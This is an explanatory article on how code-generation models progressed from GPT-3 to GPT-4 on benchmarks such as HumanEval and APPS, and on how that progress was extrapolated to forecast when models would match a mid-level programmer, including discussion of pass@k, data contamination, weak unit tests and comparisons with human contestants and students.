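# Code generation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and forecasts of mid-level programmer performance

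## Models, programming tests and the meaning of "mid-level programmer"

Code generation means producing a program's source code from a description in ordinary language. Early systems relied on hand-built rules, which were rigid and hard to extend. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, have since replaced them. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2024) traces this shift model by model.

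Between 2020 and March 2023, OpenAI's models went from solving almost none of a standard set of short Python problems to solving two thirds of them. Many people extrapolated from that rise and asked when a model would match a mid-level programmer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a prediction in nearly those words in January 2025. There is no agreed test for "mid-level programmer", and forecasts differ in large part because forecasters define the term differently.

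### The models, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody had trained it specifically to program, but it could write simple Python functions from a docstring, the short description at the start of a function. This surprising ability led to Codex, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues described in July 2021 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They continued training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code.

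A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. When OpenAI (2021) opened Codex to other businesses that August, it said Codex could take in 14 kilobytes of Python at a time, compared with 4 for GPT-3. Fourteen kilobytes is a few hundred lines, far less than a commercial codebase. OpenAI retired the Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a software engineering agent.

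GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose series that OpenAI described as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model whose training, according to OpenAI (2022), had finished early that year. A plot of scores against dates can use either the end of training or the release, and for ChatGPT the choice moves the point by most of a year.

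GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores but does not disclose its size, training data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Outsiders who wanted to relate GPT-4's scores to its compute had to estimate the compute.

### How a model that predicts text writes code

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Source code is also text, and public repositories contain many functions with a description of their purpose just above them. After training on enough of these examples, a model given a description is likely to continue it with a function that does what the description says.

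In one problem from Chen and colleagues, the prompt contains a function name, `incr_list`, an instruction to return a list with its elements incremented by 1, and an example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4. The model samples one token at a time, adding each to the text, until the output starts something new, such as a second function. The largest Codex model got this problem right about nine times in ten. Another prompt supplied a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model had to write the function that unscrambles it. It succeeded about once in two hundred attempts.

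The model generates code one token at a time and cannot go back to change a token. It doesn't run the code, so it gets no error messages. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI added a second stage of training in which people ranked alternative answers and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. This made the models better at following requests, but they still generated each answer in one pass.

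The single-pass scores of 2020 to 2023 do not reflect two later additions, agents and reasoning models. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the surrounding software, called a scaffold, carries it out and returns the result as text. The model can then respond to a failed test. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 (announced in December 2024), is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before it answers. A forecaster who extended the earlier scores was therefore extrapolating from a more limited kind of system.

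### Scoring by unit tests

The standard benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released alongside Codex. It has 164 Python problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check its output. A solution counts only if it passes every test for that problem.

The older way to evaluate a model's code was to measure its overlap with a reference answer. This works badly because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from their model often had higher overlap scores than right ones. They also pointed out that programmers already use tests to decide whether to accept new code.

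They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already held more than ten repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to program, a problem known as contamination. Writing the problems by hand guards against this only at first, since a published benchmark can end up in later training data.

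Because a model draws its tokens partly at random, it may fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. The usual measure is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, the tester generates n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one, and averaging over the problems gives the benchmark score.

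Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. The other 7 fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 from the 30% gives only 83%, and Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased. It treats an estimate from ten attempts as the true success rate, so its results are too low on average for any k above 1. Their own tests used 200 attempts per problem.

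Scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the correct attempt, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion from Copilot usually has no tests ready for that. Pass@1 is closer to what that programmer gets, and a trend line that mixes the two measures is misleading.

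### What a mid-level programmer does

The forecasts are worth scoring if "mid-level programmer" means a professional with roughly two to six years' experience who completes ordinary tasks in an existing codebase with little supervision. Employers' descriptions fit this definition fairly well. One example is the *Dev Career Framework*, the job ladder at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers. GitLab expects an intermediate engineer to handle all but large issues independently, and large ones too if the requirements and design are clear. The engineer also reviews colleagues' code, debugs problems in the live product and cleans up code that will cause trouble later. GitLab still expects the engineer to need supervision to finish whole projects on time.

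Senior programmers differ from mid-level ones mostly in the ambiguity they can handle and the breadth of their work. In GitLab's *Dev Career Framework*, a senior engineer can deliver even when the requirements are unclear. British role profiles from the Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP) make a similar distinction. A *Developer* builds tested components and helps keep them running, while a *Senior Developer* leads sets of related work and understands the whole system.

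Writing new functions is a small part of this work. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, 12% on communication and meetings, 9% on debugging and 5% on code review. These are self-reports from one company, only 8% of the people invited answered, and a security drive was under way at the time. Other methods give different figures. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites an earlier estimate of 6.4 hours of review a week, compared with two hours if the Microsoft developers' 5% is applied to a 40-hour week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites one study that puts coding above 60% of working time, but only because it counts debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) as coding.

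Developers spend much of the remaining time reading existing code, which HumanEval doesn't test because its problems have no codebase to understand. For *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing firms for two weeks, or 3,148 working hours, and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. The recording software left out meetings and idle periods, so this is a share of time at the computer and does not conflict with the Microsoft figures. Most of the developers who signed up had five years' experience or less, which makes the study especially relevant to mid-level programmers. Junior developers spent a larger share of their time on comprehension than senior ones, and projects in maintenance required more of it than new ones.

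A programming test also has no client whose needs the programmer must work out. In its 2021 announcement, OpenAI divided writing code into breaking a problem into simpler ones and matching those to existing code, and said Codex was best at the matching. Both steps assume the programmer already knows what to build. In 2022, OpenAI listed as one of ChatGPT's limitations that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, when ideally it would ask.

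The MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson described an experiment on his site, Essence of Software, in which he gave ChatGPT an abstract specification for connecting nodes in a graph. He didn't tell it that the nodes were social network users and the connections were friendships. The resulting code made friendship one-way, so if he befriended you, he could read your posts but you could not read his. When he stated the purpose, ChatGPT produced correct code that also let users read their own posts, which he had forgotten to specify. A mid-level programmer given the first version would ideally have asked what the nodes represented.

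### Three readings of the target

"Matching a mid-level programmer" can mean at least three things, and forecasters have used all of them, often without saying which.

- (a) Set problems: the model does as well as a given share of people on the same fixed questions, for example in a contest or a job interview.
- (b) Task length: the model finishes tasks that take an experienced engineer a given time. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, normally 50%.
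- (c) Accepted changes: the model produces changes to real software that its maintainers accept, with little supervision.

Reading (c) is closest to the job as employers describe it, and reading (a) is furthest from it but easiest to measure. Reading (b) falls between them because a long task usually involves more than one function, but whoever sets it may have already removed all the ambiguity.

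*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades programming tasks by scope (one function, a larger self-contained unit, or a whole project), by the difficulty of the logic, and by how much a human intervenes. Many popular benchmarks are narrow in scope, with medium to hard logic. Refactoring often involves easy logic, but a small change can spread through the entire codebase, and success includes qualities such as readability that unit tests don't check. Benchmark problems can therefore require harder logic than a programmer's job does while being far easier in scope.

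### The two steps of a forecast

Every forecast of this kind involves extending a measured score into the future, then converting the projected score into a claim about the job. Either step can be wrong even if the other is right.

GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Two more gains of that size would put a model above 100%, so the gains have to shrink, and a forecaster has to assume when. The systems also change, and a curve fitted to single-pass models doesn't account for agents. If agents help a lot, the forecast will underestimate the pace of progress.

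Forecasters can predict a model's test score accurately and still be wrong about how well it would do a programmer's job. OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The GPT-4 Technical Report, which presents this result, also describes GPT-4 as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. The pass rate doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would misread a request or break a distant part of a codebase.

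The conversion can also be too pessimistic. GPT-4's Codeforces rating put it below the 5th percentile of contestants, which under reading (a) is far below a competent professional. Yet in another of his experiments, Jackson had ChatGPT write a program of about a hundred lines to read his father's family-tree file, and he found no bugs in it. It then failed to lay the tree out legibly, which was a design problem. Parsing a file is ordinary paid work that requires little contest skill.

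Which step is harder depends on which of the three readings is used. Under (a), scores are plentiful and the first step is comparatively easy, but the conversion has to cover nearly everything in GitLab's job description. Under (c), there is little left to convert, but the first step is hard because maintainers' judgements are slow and expensive to collect and vary from project to project, and in March 2023 there was hardly any record of them to extrapolate from.

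## Scores on short programming problems from GPT-3 to GPT-4

HumanEval and APPS give the clearest record of how code generation improved between 2020 and 2023. Both benchmarks consist of self-contained Python problems with unit tests.

### What the problems look like

For each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model has to write one function. In one problem of medium difficulty, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because positions in Python start at zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. A correct solution fits on one line, and Codex got the problem right in about one of every six attempts. Chen and colleagues compare some of the benchmark's problems to simple interview questions for software jobs.

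APPS is larger and harder. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, Kattis and Codeforces, and split them evenly between training and testing models. The descriptions average 293 words, and most test problems require a whole program that reads input and prints output.

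In one APPS problem, the program must count how many substrings (unbroken runs of digits) of a given string of digits form an even number. The string 1234 has six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, solved this problem after extra training on Python code and on APPS. Its program tried every substring and passed all 18 tests.

The problems come in three levels of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect most programmers with one or two years' experience to be able to answer the introductory problems, so a mid-level programmer should manage most of them. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews, and competition problems match those in the most advanced school and university contests.

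### The scores

The Codex paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 report give these HumanEval scores, with one attempt per problem. Codex-S is Codex trained further on short, correct functions.

| Model | Date | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 0% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | July 2021 | 28.8% |
| Codex-S (12 billion parameters) | July 2021 | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67.0% |

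The figure for GPT-3 is indirect evidence about the full 175-billion-parameter model, because the largest general-purpose GPT model in the detailed results of Chen and colleagues has 12 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the full model on 5,000 problems from APPS, giving it two worked examples before each one, and it solved 3. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, which stop a program from running.

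Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when given a hundred attempts at each, slightly more than GPT-4 solved with one. Much of the progress after July 2021 was therefore in getting the answer right the first time.

OpenAI's 67.0% is for the base GPT-4 model, before training on human preferences. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured a much higher 88.4% for GPT-4, using one answer per problem and choosing the most likely token at each step. ChatGPT scored 73.2% in the same test, far above the 48.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5. The extra training, the prompt and the way of choosing tokens could each account for part of these differences. The 21-point gap between the two GPT-4 scores is larger than the 19-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's own results, so a trend that mixes scores from different laboratories can create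 or hide a gain as large as the one between those two models.

Scores on APPS rose steeply too. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with CodeChain, a method in which the model revises its own solutions over several rounds.

| Model and method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, two worked examples | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
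| Codex, one attempt | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| GPT-3.5 with CodeChain | 54.5% | 28.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | 71.1% | 55.0% | 23.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the later models had a better method as well as better training. Solutions to many APPS problems had also been on the internet for years. Even so, GPT-4 with CodeChain failed more than a quarter of the problems that Hendrycks and colleagues thought a programmer with a year or two of experience could solve.

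### Where the gain came from

The earliest large jump in the first table came from a smaller model. Codex had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters but solved about twenty times as many introductory APPS problems. The main difference was the training data. GPT-3 learned from general text that included some code, whereas OpenAI had trained Codex further on a large body of Python.

Chen and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that training data matters. GPT-J is an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and about 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. It scored 11.6% on HumanEval, roughly the same as a version of Codex with one-twentieth as many parameters. They also found that starting Codex from a trained GPT model, rather than from scratch, made training faster but did not improve the final result. GPT's earlier training on English apparently added little once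 the model had been trained on enough Python.

Size does matter when the data stay the same. Codex models ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters, and a selection of their scores looks like this:

- 12 million parameters: 2.0%
- 85 million: 8.2%
- 300 million: 13.2%
- 2.5 billion: 21.4%
- 12 billion: 28.8%

A thousandfold increase in size therefore bought about 27 percentage points.

Further tuning on suitable examples raised scores again. For Codex-S, Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation sites. They added about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, recording each function's inputs and outputs while the projects' own tests ran. They then had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, judging them either ambiguous or too hard. Training on the remainder raised the 12-billion-parameter model's HumanEval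 score from 28.8% to 37.7%. The training examples had the same form as HumanEval's problems, though, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

A better way of choosing among attempts can help as much as a new model. When Codex-S wrote 100 solutions and the researchers kept the one with the highest average probability per token, the score rose to 44.5% without running any tests. OpenAI lists a stronger example in its comparison of GPT-4 with earlier systems. CodeT, a 2022 method in which a model writes its own tests and uses them to pick a solution, brought GPT-3.5 to 65.8%, within two points of the GPT-4 base model's score with one attempt.

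Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the 19-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in this way, because the company kept the details of GPT-4 secret. A forecaster who expected another generation to add another 19 points was extrapolating without knowing how much each cause had contributed, and those contributions could be different in a future model.

### Extending the line from March 2023

A forecaster in March 2023 predicting when a model would reach 90% on HumanEval could have used two scores: Codex's 28.8% in July 2021 and GPT-4's 67.0% twenty months later.

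The simplest method is to extrapolate the score linearly in percentage points. The score rose by 38.2 points in 20 months, or 1.91 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 23 points would take 12 months, until about March 2024, and the score would reach 100% in August 2024.

A straight line in log-odds avoids this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The calculation is:

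- Codex: ln(0.288 / 0.712) = −0.905
- GPT-4: ln(0.670 / 0.330) = 0.708
- Target: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.197

The log-odds rose by 1.613 in 20 months. At that rate, the remaining 1.489 would take 18.5 months, until about the end of September 2024. There was some reason to prefer extrapolating in log-odds, because Chen and colleagues had found that Codex's scores traced an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line in log-odds also produces an S-shaped curve in percentage points. But their curve doesn't show how scores change over time, which the forecaster needs to know.

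A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit can't reveal the method's error. Changing the starting point is one way to see it. Codex-S is one alternative, since it was just as available as Codex in July 2021. GPT-3.5 is a later one, which this table dates by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Starting point | 90% by a line in percentage points | 90% by a line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
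| Codex, 28.8% | March 2024 | end of September 2024 |
| Codex-S, 37.7% | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| GPT-3.5, 48.1% | July 2023 | September 2023 |

The dates cover almost two years, and every one of them uses OpenAI's published scores.

Progress was at the fast end of this range. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, reports that by October 2023 a method called Reflexion was solving more than 90% of HumanEval. Like today's agents, Reflexion gives a model feedback on a failed attempt and has it try again, so this was not a single-pass score. The Codex line in percentage points put 90% at least five months too late, and the log-odds line put it about a year too late. In a single pass, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in the 2023 test by Liu and colleagues, three problems short of 90%. Had the straight line started from that score instead of 67.0%, it would have reached 90% within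 a month.

A very crude method predicted when the score would be reached to within about a year, and the better of the two Codex lines came within months. A large part of the remaining error came from the starting measurement rather than the trend.

Even an exact date would have been little help in predicting when a model could do a mid-level programmer's job. One reason is that Codex failed more often as tasks gained steps. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a piece of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and strung them together into longer and longer descriptions. Each added instruction cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, Codex would complete a five-step description between 16 and 81 times less often than a one-step description. A person who can carry out two such steps in order can usually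 carry out ten. In another case, the description told Codex to subtract 4 from two variables and return the product of four numbers, but Codex changed only one of the variables and multiplied only two numbers.

Requirements at work often have many steps, while HumanEval's descriptions are brief. A HumanEval score alone would not show whether a model can handle many-step requirements. The score could rise greatly while the model still struggled with them, or rise only a few points even though the model had overcome that weakness.

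### Had the models seen the answers?

The extrapolation also depends on the scores reflecting the models' actual ability. The most obvious worry is contamination. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued soon after GPT-4's release that OpenAI may have tested the model on its training data.

OpenAI checked whether the test problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It removed spaces and symbols from each problem, picked three random pieces of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. A quarter of HumanEval's problems produced a match. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, 1.4 points below its score on the full test. If the check is right, contamination explains almost none of the 38-point rise since Codex.

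OpenAI acknowledges that the check has limits. It can miss a problem whose wording has changed slightly, and it can flag a coincidental match. It also doesn't cover the answers, so it would not find a copied solution posted without its question. But the dates support OpenAI's conclusion. HumanEval appeared in July 2021, and the great majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021, so solutions had little time to spread across the internet.

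Contest problems had been online for much longer, and the evidence of contamination is stronger for them. In March 2023 Horace He, who co-created APPS, tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes being among the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. However, twenty hand-picked problems are a small sample, and the newer ones could have been harder.

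In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) cited He's test and repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often it might have appeared in a model's training data. They then estimated how this count and the problem's difficulty affected the share of tests that GPT-4's program passed.

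For the older problems, the odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% with each unit on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions, after adjusting for difficulty. For the newer problems, the effect was zero. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination, because a problem's popularity should help a model only if the model has seen the problem. But the 4.5% effect is modest, and harder problems had lower pass rates on both sides of the cutoff, whereas a model that had memorised everything would do about equally well on easy and hard problems.

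Roberts and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. The effect of GitHub mentions was about ten times as large there, and GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff. This result is more dramatic but less informative about programming, because they asked GPT-4 for the final number rather than a program. On a puzzle that needs heavy computation, remembering the number may be the only practical way to get it right.

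Contamination remained a problem after GPT-4. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's results on programming tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the earlier tasks and 32.8% of the later ones in Java, and 35.8% and 21.6% in Scala. In Haskell and OCaml, which have far less code online, its score was low throughout and did not fall. Harder tasks in the later period would probably have lowered the scores in all four languages, so the difference between languages points to contamination.

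Together, these checks suggest that contamination inflated GPT-4's results on old contest problems considerably but its HumanEval score only slightly. HumanEval's problems and solutions had far more chance to enter the training data of models trained in later years.

### Wrong programs that passed

HumanEval's tests were also too easy to pass. In one problem, the function has to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose the mistake, so the program counted as correct.

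Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to find such errors. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads a correct solution and proposes about 30 difficult inputs.
2. A program makes small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
3. For about half the problems, hand-written rules discard inputs that the function was never supposed to handle.
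4. The system runs the model's program and the correct solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs.

The result, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems with an average of 764 tests each, about 80 times as many as before. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Two open models built on Meta's Code Llama had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

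Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One that was meant to check whether a date is valid rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets.

APPS has a milder version of the same weakness. Some of its test problems have only two tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues inspected a model's passing solutions to 12 of these and found that 8 were wrong. Wrong solutions that pass have little effect when a benchmark has thousands of problems, but more when a model solves only a few dozen of them.

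HumanEval can also understate a model's ability. Liu and colleagues note that some of its problem descriptions are vague, so a model can write a reasonable program and fail because the tests are based on a different reading. They did not measure how often this happens. Adding tests lowered the scores of nearly every model, strong and weak, but the upward trend remained. GPT-4 had almost reached 90% on the original HumanEval but was still 14 points short of that on HumanEval+.

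### Newer tests, and the end of HumanEval's usefulness

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses contamination by continually adding new problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recording the date of each contest. Testers can then exclude problems that appeared before a model's training data ended. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. The benchmark also includes tasks other than writing a program from a description, such as repairing a faulty program after seeing the error or predicting a program's output.

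Comparing scores by publication date showed signs of contamination in some models but not others. A base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September, when the DeepSeek models were released. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff in late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop. The affected models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the training data contained a lot of LeetCode and much less of AtCoder.

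LiveCodeBench also showed that HumanEval no longer distinguished well between models. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by only 4.3 points on HumanEval+ but by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 23.6%. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Jain and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in open models with extra tuning, while base models and commercial models tended to do about equally well on both benchmarks. They suspect the tuning fitted the open models to HumanEval's style of problem.

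Even with new problems, LiveCodeBench still consists of contest puzzles with complete descriptions. It leaves out problems with several correct answers because they can't be checked against a fixed output, but a mid-level programmer's tasks usually have several acceptable answers. The benchmark also needs a steady supply of new problems, since each new model has a later training cutoff that makes more of the old ones unusable.

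HumanEval is now saturated. Each problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so once the best models score above 90%, they differ by only a handful of problems, and the test's original answer key had 18 errors. A high score still rules out a very weak model, but it can no longer show which of two strong models is better, and scores are too close to 100% for a trend line to continue much further.

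## Contests, interviews and courses: comparisons with people

HumanEval has no human score to compare with a model's, so forecasters judging how far GPT-4 was from a mid-level programmer needed tests that people also take. In 2022 and 2023, researchers tested models on programming contests, mock job interviews and university courses. The results varied widely. GPT-4 passed mock interviews and two Python courses in the same year that its contest rating put it among the bottom 5% of competitors.

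### AlphaCode, the average contestant

A typical programming contest gives competitors between five and ten problems and about three hours. Hidden tests check whether each program is correct and fast enough. In one Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, the program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether a typist could produce the second by typing the first and pressing backspace in place of some of its letters. Each backspace removes two letters, the one the typist skipped and the one before it. The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so it can't try every combination. The contestant has to work out that the program should compare the strings from the end.

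DeepMind's AlphaCode found it. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, simulated the system's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode tackled a problem in four steps:

1. It wrote a huge number of programs, up to a million, half in Python and half in C++.
2. It discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, usually about 99% of them.
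3. It ran the rest on extra inputs supplied by a second model, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

The grouping helps because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones go wrong in many different ways.

On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, so it was slightly worse than the median entrant. The figure ranged from 21% in its best contest to 74% in its worst. The average also depends on an assumption about AlphaCode's speed, because Codeforces penalises late solutions and the entry was simulated. It would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalty and 77.2% with the largest.

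Li and colleagues also estimated a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than that of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months, although the same performance ranked just below the median within contests. They suspect that strong competitors enter more often, which makes the field in any one contest tougher than the list of active users. They also point out that both groups are self-selected. Most working programmers never enter a contest, so neither figure shows where a mid-level programmer would have placed.

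### GPT-4's rating of 392

A year later, OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for GPT-3.5. It tested both models on ten recent contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts per problem. A Codeforces rating works much like a chess rating: it rises when a contestant does better than the rating predicts and falls when they do worse. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times, repeatedly adjusting the rating for the result until it stopped changing, and averaged the final ratings.

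In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and its rating settled at zero. If that share holds for GPT-4 alone, its average rating of 392 means that its other simulations averaged about 780. In its best contest, GPT-4 reached about 1300, higher than AlphaCode's average.

OpenAI also tested the models on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The results depended heavily on difficulty:

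| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |

The model would have seemed like a good candidate in an interview with easy questions, but a poor one if the questions were hard.

### Interviews, courses and Codewars

Microsoft researchers were much more impressed. For their 2023 study *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they gave an early version of GPT-4 mock technical interviews on LeetCode. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that the model passed several, and that the researchers thought it could in theory be hired as an entry-level developer. That is one level below mid-level, and the claim covers only the part of hiring that uses set problems.

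*Large Language Models Can Outperform Human Programmers*, from Duke University, makes a more direct comparison. The researchers, Ji and Hou, gave contest problems to seven models, ran the resulting programs on sites such as LeetCode and compared the results with published statistics on human participants. The comparison favoured the models, though the people in it were again those who had chosen to compete.

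University courses have a pass mark, which makes a model's score easier to interpret. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 599 exercises from three Python courses. Two of the courses use only multiple-choice questions and require at least 70% on each of five tests. A tuned version of GPT-3 passed none of these ten tests, GPT-3.5 passed four, and GPT-4 passed all ten, scoring 85% and 90% overall in the two courses.

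In the third course, eight programming projects make up most of the grade. An automatic grader scored each submission and explained what was wrong, and the researchers passed these comments back to the model until it got full marks or stopped changing its answer. GPT-3.5 earned 54% of the points on the first try and 66% after feedback. GPT-4 earned 72% and then 83%, which Savelka and colleagues thought would almost certainly be enough for a student to pass. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, published by the same team in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, had found that the models of the time could not pass these courses, a result that was out of date by June.

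Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas*, looked for the level of difficulty at which GPT models fail. Codewars ranks its exercises from 8 kyu (easiest) to 1 kyu (hardest). With feedback on its mistakes, GPT-4 solved all three problems the researchers tried at each level from 8 to 4 kyu, but none of the three at 3 kyu. The researchers attributed this boundary largely to the design of the models, which they believed could not check their own work or think creatively. The drop from all to none is striking, though three problems per level is a very small sample.

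Other studies had no human comparison. Moussiades and Zografos (2023), in *OpenAI's GPT4 as Coding Assistant*, graded a handful of Java tasks by hand. GPT-4 wrote a working noughts-and-crosses program at the first attempt and then added an opponent that never loses, which GPT-3.5 could not do even after several corrections. Moussiades and Zografos called GPT-4's performance outstanding and expected it to reorganise software development. The tasks show a gap between the two models, but a competent student could also have done them.

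### Why the verdicts on GPT-4 differed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who the model is compared with. An ordinary beginner has to be able to reach a course's pass mark. Codeforces ranks a model against people who solve algorithm problems for fun, many of them every week. A professional programmer with four years' experience could easily pass the course and do badly in the contest, just as GPT-4 did.

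The number of attempts matters as well. GPT-4 had ten tries at each Codeforces problem, whereas AlphaCode could write up to a million programs and choose ten to submit. On a separate set of contest problems, Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode, with ten submissions allowed, solved 21% when it chose them from a thousand programs and 34% when it chose from a million. In the course projects, GPT-4 could use the grader's comments to fix its errors over repeated attempts. It also received partial credit there, whereas a Codeforces program that fails one hidden test does not solve the problem.

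Contest problems are also new when the contest is held, while interview and course material may have been online for years. GPT-4 did much better on old Codeforces problems than on recent ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some Codewars problems were likewise in GPT-3.5's training data, because it solved two difficult but well-known ones straight away.

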